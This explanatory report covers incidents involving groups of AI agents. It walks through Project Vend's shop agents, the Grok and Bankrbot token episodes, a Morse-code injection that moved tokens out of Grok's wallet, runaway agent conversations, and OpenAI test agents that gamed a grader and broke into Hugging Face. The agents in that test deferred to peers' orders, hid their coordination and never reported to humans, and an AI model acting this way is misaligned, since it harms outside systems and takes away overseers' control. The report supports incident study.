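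A manager like this adds little protection. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the shopkeeper and the manager each wrongly accept 10% of illegal contracts. Only 1% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% would if they made exactly the same mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

Claudius also made mistakes on its own. It tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted one person's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

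Even so, money-losing weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could also see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Firmer prompts reduced unwise discounts and stopped the pair's all-night conversations. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

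Anthropic says the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour. That seems plausible, but the company kept changing the models, tools and prompts, and had no comparison shop without a manager. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. We therefore can't say how much any one change contributed.

### Whether an office counts as the public

Both trials count as deployments in the sense used here because the agents did real work. The shop eventually had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and real possessions changed owners in Project Deal. But a deployment in a company's own office is not public, and there are good reasons to expect strangers to behave differently from employees.

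Project Deal's participants were coworkers who volunteered and spent money from their employer. One asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were his coworkers. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with a self-selected group, and says its hands-off design does not reflect how agents should be deployed. This office trial can show what agents do, but because Anthropic supplied every model and could read every message, it is a poor guide to whether a developer would hear about the same behaviour in somebody else's market.

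The shop's customers were a tougher test, since many of them tried to trick the agent. Anthropic later handed the system to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, in a newsroom it did not control. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

The newspaper's own story describes one trick that worked through both agents. People gave Claudius a fake document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and ended all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two discussed it between themselves, Seymour accepted it and everything became free. A manager that checked the document independently could have stopped this.

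Neither trial had rival shops selling the same goods week after week, so neither could provide much evidence about the price collusion that researchers study in simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena.

### Grok, Bankr and the DRB token

Public cases of agents prompting one another into transactions have mainly involved creating memecoins, cryptocurrency tokens that people trade largely for fun or speculation. An early example is Luminous, from November 2024. According to The Defiant's *Clanker Gives Rise to AI Memecoin Boom on Base*, a user of the social network Farcaster proposed a token to an AI agent called aethernet, which suggested using Clanker, another agent, which creates tokens on request. Luminous reached a market value of more than $10 million.

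A similar exchange took place on X in March 2025 between Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a bot that creates tokens and makes payments in response to posts. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) gives the fullest account. A user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that Bankrbot would create. Grok proposed "DebtReliefBot", or DRB, and Bankrbot created the token through Clanker. Other users then got Grok to suggest 16 more.

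DRB's market value rose above $30 million, according to The Block. Bankrbot automatically opens a cryptocurrency wallet for anyone who interacts with it, and the wallet it had opened for Grok's account accumulated more than half a million dollars in trading fees. Bankrbot's founder then stopped the bot from responding to Grok. He told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

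Grok's role is easy to exaggerate. The Block describes the creation of its wallet as a standard feature of Bankrbot, whereas the AI-written summary in an OECD incident monitor entry, *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), says Grok "exploited a loophole" to create it. The Block also reports that the wallet was short of the Bankr tokens then needed to launch anything, and that somebody in the Bankrbot community sent them. Grok's post, as quoted by ForkLog, only suggests a name and a ticker symbol "for BankrBot deployment", and according to Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025), the user deployed the token.

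"Mixed" is the best label for this case. The transaction depended on two systems interacting, because without Bankrbot, Grok's reply would have been a harmless suggestion. But people asked for the names, supplied the missing tokens and bought the results, and there is little sign of agents doing business on their own initiative.

### The Morse code transfer

The same pair caused a real loss on 4 May 2026, when Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* puts their value at between $155,000 and $200,000. Together with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, it gives this sequence:

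1. The attacker reportedly sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which expanded the wallet's power to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok replied publicly in plain English. The reply tagged Bankrbot and contained an order to send the tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out.

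The blockchain record confirms the transfer. The use of Morse code is less certain, because the attacker's post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned.

This is the clearest public case of a loss that depended on two agents. Translating Morse code is an ordinary task for a chatbot, and Bankrbot is designed to obey a wallet's owner. Together, these behaviours let anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence spend the money in Grok's wallet. The loss still depended on an attacker's instruction. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have prevented it, even if both agents had behaved the same way.

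Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to stop one language model from feeding malicious instructions to another. Bankr left out that protection when it rewrote the bot. According to Bankr's founder in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, xAI had no administrator for the wallet. Whoever controlled Grok's account on X controlled the money. An AI company's model can therefore end up holding a valuable wallet because of a feature that another company built.

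Another well-known loss does not belong in this category. In March 2025, a cryptocurrency agent called aixbt lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker allegedly broke into the agent's control panel and queued two fraudulent instructions. The agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", but Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a person affiliated with the project who denied that anyone had tricked the agent. If the break-in happened as alleged, this was a security breach involving one agent, and the agent's own explanation was wrong.

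### How much agents really buy

Payment records might be a better guide to the size of agent commerce than a handful of stories. The main source of these records is x402, a system that lets software pay for things online. A program requests data, and the server replies with a price. The program then signs a payment, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A go-between called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

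Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million such payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. The remaining 15% went to a recipient with no identified link to the payer.

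The facilitator covers the fees on such circular payments, so an operator who wants a service to look popular, or hopes to earn a reward for activity, can make many of them for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. They could confirm only $187,861 as having reached a recognisable service, though up to $20.3 million may have been genuine.

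*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, using data collected in early August 2026. The payments were worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a market in small, repeated services. But one operator can own many receiving wallets, so the ratio of five sellers to each buyer could also reflect the internal transfers that Ling and colleagues describe.

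Registrations are also a poor measure of trade. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in a public registry that spans many blockchains. Nearly 62% were on BNB Smart Chain, where there was only about one feedback record for every 20 identities.

Even a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents' purchases from scripts' purchases. Hodge began with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

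A loose test then counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in an agent registry or to have paid more than one seller. Of the remaining money, 0.6% passed the strict test and 7.5% passed the loose one, or about $154,000 and $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge puts current agent volume at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, apparently based on the strict test, since the loose one would give an average of about $120,000. The true amount could be higher than either total, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would look like a script and fail both tests.

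On that monthly estimate, the 69 agents in Anthropic's office did at least a third as much business in one week as all identifiable agents on x402 do in a month. Buyers on x402 also often pay for data or computing services, with no selling agent to bargain with.

New venues for trade between agents keep opening. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports on a cryptocurrency exchange's market where agents can hire and pay one another, and Lane's *Hagglebee* (2026) introduces a classified-ads board for agents. These announcements show that the venues exist, but to learn what agents do there, we would need the operators to publish completed deals, the instructions the agents were given, and enough of the conversations to see which agent caused what.

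## Case reports of runaway exchanges between agents

When two agents bargain over a folding bike, the sale ends the conversation. Many conversations between agents have no natural end like that, and some turn into runaway exchanges that last for hours. Of the five best-documented cases, only two were accidental exchanges between agents, one at a journalist's startup and one in Anthropic's office shop.

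### Why agents keep replying

Most agents do nothing until something triggers them. Evan Ratliff, a journalist, staffed a small company with AI agents for his podcast. Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025) explains how he set them up on Lindy, a commercial platform for building agents. Each one worked roughly like this:

1. An email or a Slack message arrives and triggers the agent.
2. The model decides whether the message needs a response. If not, the agent stops.
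3. Otherwise, the agent checks its memory file and does any work required, such as searching the web.
4. The agent sends a reply.
5. The agent adds a summary of the interaction to its memory.

This works well with a person, because people stop writing once they have what they want. But if the other party is an agent with the same setup, the reply in step 4 triggers step 1 for that agent. No step counts the replies or checks whether the conversation still has a purpose. Only the decision in step 2 can stop the exchange, and a model trained to be helpful can nearly always find something to add.

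An agent can't end an exchange by saying goodbye, because the goodbye is another message that others can reply to. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it had no way to mute anyone and replied again whenever someone new addressed it. OpenClaw's scheduled check-ins avoid this problem. An agent with nothing to report returns a fixed code, which the software discards before anyone else can react to it.

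Conversations among larger groups of agents are much harder to stop. Suppose each agent independently answers each message with a fixed probability. If two agents each answer 95% of messages, their conversation will last 20 messages on average. If they each answer 30%, it will usually end after one or two.

If five agents share a channel and each replies at random to 30% of the messages it reads, each message reaches four other agents and draws 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 replies on average. Because that is more than one, the conversation tends to grow, even though every agent ignores most of what it reads. With five agents, this happens at any reply rate above 25%. Real agents do not decide at random, but the calculation fits Ratliff's experience. He found it almost impossible to hold a meeting with more than two agents without setting off an endless chain of replies.

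### What a long exchange costs

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software usually sends it the whole conversation every time. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text slightly shorter than a word.

In a conversation of 1,000 turns with 500 tokens in each message, an agent reads no history on the first turn, 500 tokens on the second, 1,000 on the third, and 499,500 on the last. The total is 500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999), or about 250 million tokens, which costs about $750 at an assumed price of $3 per million. The messages contain only half a million tokens, so nearly all the money is spent on re-reading.

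Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost, because the model reads the history twice as often and the history is twice as long on average. The table compares this with the cost of a system that sends only the latest 100 messages.

| Turns | Tokens read, full history | Cost, full history | Cost, latest 100 messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 million | $7 | $7 |
| 500 | 62 million | $187 | $67 |
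| 1,000 | 250 million | $749 | $142 |
| 2,000 | 1 billion | $2,999 | $292 |

The last column is more realistic for very long exchanges, because every model can process only so much text at once and the software eventually has to cut or summarise the history. After that, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. Many providers also charge less for text that the model has processed recently. But agents often send the model more than the conversation. OpenClaw, for example, includes the agent's instruction files on every turn.

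This arithmetic can help check anonymous stories about enormous bills. If a model can read at most a million tokens at once, a turn costs no more than about $3 at the assumed price. Two agents would need nearly 18,000 turns to spend $50,000, which would take about two days at one turn every ten seconds. That could happen if nobody was watching, but a story that gives neither the number of turns nor the duration can't be checked.

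### Evan Ratliff's startup

Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, had five agents in June 2025. One Monday he asked them on Slack what they had done at the weekend, and they invented hikes around San Francisco. Ratliff joked that it sounded like "an offsite in the making", and the agents started planning one. They suggested brainstorming on the trail, reviewing code at scenic overlooks, and holding a poll on dates.

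Ratliff tried to contain this by asking Kyle, the agent acting as chief executive, to put the options in a spreadsheet. But he had forgotten to give the agents the ability to make spreadsheets. Kyle promised to produce one and never did, while another agent asked how it was coming along. Because the agents could not finish the task, it never gave them a reason to stop.

Ratliff then logged off to work. When he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages. He asked them to stop, but his requests triggered even more messages. Some agents replied that they had noticed the request to stop discussing the trip. The exchange ended only when the agents had used up the $30 of credit he had loaded onto Lindy.

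The harm was trivial, at no more than 20 cents a message. But the prepaid balance was the only limit on the exchange, and Ratliff had not set it up for that purpose. A company that pays by monthly invoice might have had no limit.

Some later reports misreport how the exchange ended. Rock-Torcivia (2026) writes in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff shut the agents down. Ratliff's own account is more worrying, because he says he tried to stop them and failed.

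Ratliff's technical adviser, the Stanford student Maty Bohacek, wrote a script that made the agents take turns and limited the number of turns. An eight-turn meeting of four agents then cost 40 cents and ended on time, although the agents wasted some turns complimenting one another's ideas. The success of this fix supports Ratliff's explanation that the triggers caused most of the problem. In the interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (Greenberg, 2026), Ratliff says he now also tells agents in their prompts to comment only once or twice on a conversation.

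The agents were still discussing the trip after the exchange ended. The podcast episode closes with a phone call between two of them. One says it has been helping to coordinate a team hike for the first weekend in July, and the other recommends merino wool. Each agent adds its conversations to its memory file, so a plan that nobody wanted can come up again in an unrelated conversation.

This is the clearest runaway exchange on record. A person started it with a joke but did not ask for the 150 messages, and a single agent in that channel would have had only him to answer. It is slightly less clear that every such case required more than one agent, since Ratliff's agents sometimes replied to their own messages. They also spent his credit on polite answers to spam.

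### The night shift at Project Vend

Anthropic says staff sometimes woke up to find that two of its AI agents, the shopkeeper Claudius and its manager Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night, with the conversation drifting into "eternal transcendence".

The published messages read like attempts to end the exchange. Seymour announced an "ultimate final achievement". Claudius welcomed this as "the ultimate final recognition" and offered its own "ultimate final response and conclusion". One of these messages would probably have ended a conversation between people, but here each gave the other agent something new to answer.

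In their messages, the agents also give a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, but that figure is doubtful. Seymour describes it as the time the business took to go from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", though the shop was operating in two countries at most. Anthropic does not give its own figure for the length or cost of any conversation. Its staff eventually stopped the late-night talk with firmer prompts.

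Anthropic links the spiritual subject matter to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" that it had already described in the system card for Claude 4, the family that includes one of the models used in this phase of the shop. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls that when many copies of Claude talked to one another freely, basically all the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to gratitude, and then to something like bliss. Anthropic had therefore observed this drift in a pre-release evaluation before it appeared among the shop's agents. But those test conversations were meant to be open-ended, so they are better evidence of which subjects the models drift toward than of whether two working agents would stop talking.

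Ratliff doubts that outsiders can learn much from what the agents talk about. He told Greenberg that Anthropic has not published the full prompts for its vending experiments, and that a single mention of being philosophical might be enough to make agents talk that way. His own agents, which he told to play startup employees, keep talking about startups for as long as he lets them. He has a point about the content, but the failure to stop is harder to attribute to a stray phrase in one company's prompt, because it occurred in both offices, with different prompts and subjects.

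### Nine days on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* contains the longest measured exchange, although the researchers set it off deliberately. They were studying OpenClaw agents on a private Discord chat server when two of the agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to get stuck replying to each other. The owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so there was no loop. This mistake is easy to make when people and agents share a channel.

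The researchers then tried to produce a real loop in four ways:

- A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found that the files were stable, and stopped.
- The researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that Ash also had to update at every check. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
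- Ash contacted Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked it out and ended the conversation.
- The researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the owner intervened.

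The instruction in the last attempt nearly guaranteed a loop, so the attempt does not count as an episode. It mainly shows that neither agent treated nine days of follow-up questions as a reason to check with its owner. The person who gave the instruction did not own the agents, so the attempt also shows how an outsider can spend an owner's money.

The exchange used 60,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents at $3 per million. If that count covers only what the agents wrote, in about 120 messages of 500 tokens each, re-reading the full history every time would have brought the cost to about $11. The side effects matter more than the cost. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A job like that can keep running on the owner's server after the conversation ends.

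### Truth Terminal

The exchange with the most expensive consequences was meant to be endless. On 19 March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus discussed the nature of existence, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Ayrey's script told the models to explore their dreams and let their imagination be free, and that he raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. When Ratliff raised his agents' temperature, they produced gibberish about chicken soup and data rooms until he lowered it.

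Ayrey then made a bot called Truth Terminal, which posted on X. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* says he made it by training Llama 70B, an open model, on conversations with Claude Opus, whereas the LessWrong reconstruction says he trained Claude itself. CIP's version is more credible because it accompanies an interview with Ayrey and because anyone can retrain an open model at home.

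The bot promoted a joke religion based on an old internet shock image. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The Daily Dot quotes a conversation posted on Infinite Backrooms in which the bot's goals included launching a token to raise $5 million, writing fart jokes and planting forests. That October, a memecoin called GOAT appeared in response to the bot's posts, and the bot endorsed it. Within about a week, GOAT had a market value of nearly $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. GOAT was later worth more than $1 billion, according to the LessWrong reconstruction.

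That reconstruction goes too far in treating the affair as proof that AI can manipulate markets. Between the two models' conversation and the rise in price, Ayrey chose what to train the bot on, Andreessen publicised it, and thousands of people decided to buy. Ayrey also held the log-ins for the bot's X account, and the Daily Dot reports that people questioned how autonomous it was.

The original conversation does not fit the definition of a runaway exchange either, since it did what its owner wanted. Ayrey later described the project as a study of the risks of "unsupervised infinite idea generation", as quoted in Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*. He had not planned the token, though, so "mixed" is a fair label for the case. The case is good evidence that text from a conversation between models can have effects long afterwards, through a different model and website. A limit on turns would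 not necessarily prevent that, because even a short conversation can end up as training data.

### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives agents built on several companies' models a computer, email accounts and a group chat. Sage originally let people talk to the agents, but later closed the chat to the public to see what the agents would do alone.

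In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' report that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information, but most also went to addresses the agents had invented, which limited the damage.

On 25 December 2025 the organisers gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Willison, a programmer, used the project's public records to reconstruct what happened next. Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the data attached to a piece of his code, and sent him a thank-you note about six minutes later. It had already written to the creators of two other programming languages that morning, and it was looking for a fourth recipient. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language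 is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's summary, which puts the total number of emails in the hundreds.

The recipients raised the alarm. Pike responded with a furious public post, and other programmers complained too. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, said the emails had probably wasted very little time, but he told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Willison first thought Binksmith should have disabled their email accounts instead. He then realised that agents with free use of a web browser could open new accounts, so they would need an instruction either way.

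The emails went to people and did not depend on replies, so this was not a runaway exchange. It may not have been group behaviour either. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address, wrote the note and sent it by itself, which a single agent with the same goal could have done. The shared chat might have helped the idea spread to other agents, but Willison's timeline follows only one agent.

The emails could, however, have started an exchange if an agent had been answering the recipient's mail. GPT-5.2, another agent in the Village, wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line of one thank-you note. A person would gladly have left the note unanswered, but an agent might not have, since Ratliff's agents answered even product updates.

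### How common runaway exchanges are

A single well-recorded case is enough to show that agents can get stuck replying to each other, but it gives almost no indication of how often this happens. The same handful of stories could have reached the public whether one exchange in ten got stuck this way or one in ten thousand.

The people who published these accounts also had reasons to include the strange parts. Ratliff was making a podcast, and agents that planned a hike in six messages would have given him too little material for an episode. *Agents of Chaos* describes deliberate attempts to break agents, and it states that the aim was to establish that failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur.

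Loops seem far from inevitable. Two of the four attempts in that study ended without anyone stepping in, and its agents very rarely pursued a goal without detailed instructions from a person. On Moltbook, where agents mostly run on a timer, chains of replies stayed short. The risk seems highest when every message immediately triggers an agent and several agents share a channel, which is how Ratliff first set up his company.

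But published cases could also understate the problem. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven systems for running groups of agents, so the fault is not limited to Lindy or OpenClaw. Cheap loops are easy to overlook. The nine-day exchange on Discord probably cost less than a restaurant meal, and a business would be unlikely to investigate such a small charge.

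Slack or Lindy could estimate the rate of runaway exchanges by counting the conversations in which agents sent each other, say, 100 messages without a person writing anything. The model's developer would find this harder, because each turn reaches its servers as a separate request to answer a friendly message.

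## Investigations of agent groups that broke into real systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test inside OpenAI and were not in public use. OpenAI had trained the models, started every agent and kept the logs, so it was much better placed to notice group behaviour than a developer whose model runs on somebody else's forum. Its safety framework therefore had a better chance of registering this episode than any framework had of registering the other episodes.

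Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A test with impossible tasks

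The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, and intended each to work alone without internet access. To measure its models' full ability, it had also switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. The July behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often public agents would attack infrastructure.

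Some of the tasks, 30 to 40% according to ExploitGym, have no solution because the flaw does not expose the flag. An agent with an impossible task and a high limit on its reasoning would keep looking for another way to pass. Many such agents explored Artifactory, the package store they all shared, and found traces of one another.

On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

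Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

Hugging Face seemed useful to the agents because it might hold records of earlier tests. On 10 July one agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied some private data into public datasets.

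### Division of labour

PHASEONE10841 led the group only briefly. About ten hours after it started the board, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The investigators call this second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] took over much of the research.

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

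The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, or "VETO" to object to a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent announced a countdown, received no objection, and uploaded a replacement. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

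Other conventions spread by copying. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message there. A second agent apparently came up with the same idea five hours later, and this time others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, though at least one recipient trusted a signature without checking it.

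The agents still got in one another's way. One complained that another was blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause them.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. They expected the grader to disqualify any agent that had already seen its computed flag, and called such agents "poisoned". PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to take risks for the group. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent pressed the first to keep its word, arguing that the first was poisoned anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent apparently then ran the experiment.

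Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes this as agents sacrificing their own. That is fair, but an agent that already expected to fail gave up little. Agent 49903, which had proposed one of the risky experiments, cancelled its own attempt because it judged the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

### Deference and refusals

Most of the evidence about why agents joined comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. This text is an imperfect record of what caused an action, but the agents were often frank in it. Many wrote that hacking Hugging Face fell outside their task, and one added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

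Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitating agent treated the message as authorisation. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's active agents involved in the attack quickly rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked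 useful for passing the test.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Sometimes agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither account gives a total for refusals, but over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack at its height.

Agents' deference to one another sometimes prevented harm. One agent with access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected to deceiving a person was apparently 38148c, which had already helped break into a company by finding the Hugging Face credentials and developing the first successful attack.

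No agent told a human what was happening. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered doing so. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not try to find a way.

### What OpenAI noticed

The agents' messages began long before July. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

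| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message, asking others for a missing file. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop. |
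| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity takes Artifactory down, and OpenAI opens a security incident. |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online, which also clears the board. |
| 7 to 8 July | Testing resumes. Agents regain internet access and build a new board. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
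| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads staff to the agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

The agents had been leaving messages for 68 days when the alert came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The record supports this, as staff had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. However, OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

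The logs existed, and some people had read the relevant ones. The company treated the outage as a security problem and closed the known route to administrator access. Within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had found another way to communicate.

OpenAI found the agents because, after attacking Hugging Face, they attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off the alert on 19 July. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

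OpenAI also had a system that reads chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, since staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

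### Training for teamwork

OpenAI thinks its training contributed to the agents' cooperation. It trains its models to split a large job among several agents, which then exchange messages through an official tool. The internal research model had extra training in persistence and collaboration.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases of agents cooperating without the official tool. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and reply. If the exchange helped an agent complete its task, training rewarded the behaviour and made the model more likely to repeat it.

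During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the model had learned from its authorised teamwork that cooperation helps, and then cooperated where it should not have.

This explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm without a similar model that never had teamwork training. An agent could instead learn to ask for help simply because help raises its score. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that this possibility would be more worrying. A developer can change its teamwork training, but nearly all training rewards agents for completing tasks.

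Wijk and colleagues did not test either explanation, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their remit.

### How much the outside investigators could check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the events of May. The timeline of what staff knew therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, while the evidence about the agents' behaviour in July has outside support.

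The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, so they paraphrased many others. They state that the report discloses any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

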